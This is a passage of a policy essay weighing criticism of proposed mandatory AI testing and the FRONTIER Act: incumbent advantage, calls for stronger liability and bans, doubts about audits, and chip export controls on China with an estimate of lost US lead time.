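Critics of mandatory testing argue that it would protect the companies that are already ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating developers with "armies of lawyers" would let them write the rules and shut others out. He also objects that Amodei says much about controlling AI but little about controlling the officials who could block it. Amuse on X worries that if there were only a few licensed assessors and each appointment took months, a new developer might run out of money while it waited.

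The FRONTIER Act's spending limits partly address this objection, since a small company would not need a continuing assessment. But a company that grew past the limits would suddenly need one, and the established developers might already have booked the best assessors. Public funding for evaluators and a deadline for their decisions would help. A rule that benefits large companies can still be justified, because their models may be the most dangerous, but the benefit is a reason not to let them choose the tests or the testers.

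Others think the proposals are too weak. Representative Ro Khanna wants civil and criminal liability and a ban on AI that improves itself. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). thezvi supports much of Amodei's plan but doubts that audits would have enough force, because a company trying to evade the requirement for a risk report could probably write one that met the rules but revealed little.

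Developers that are not covered are a problem for both accords and laws. The White House accord has no Chinese signers, and a US law would not bind companies that operate only in China. Amodei would respond by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and stopping Chinese companies from renting computing power in foreign data centres. These restrictions would reduce how much ground US developers lose by being careful. He estimates that US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed each new generation of models by the full 90 days, US developers would lose about six months of that lead over two generations, unless Chinese developers slowed down too.
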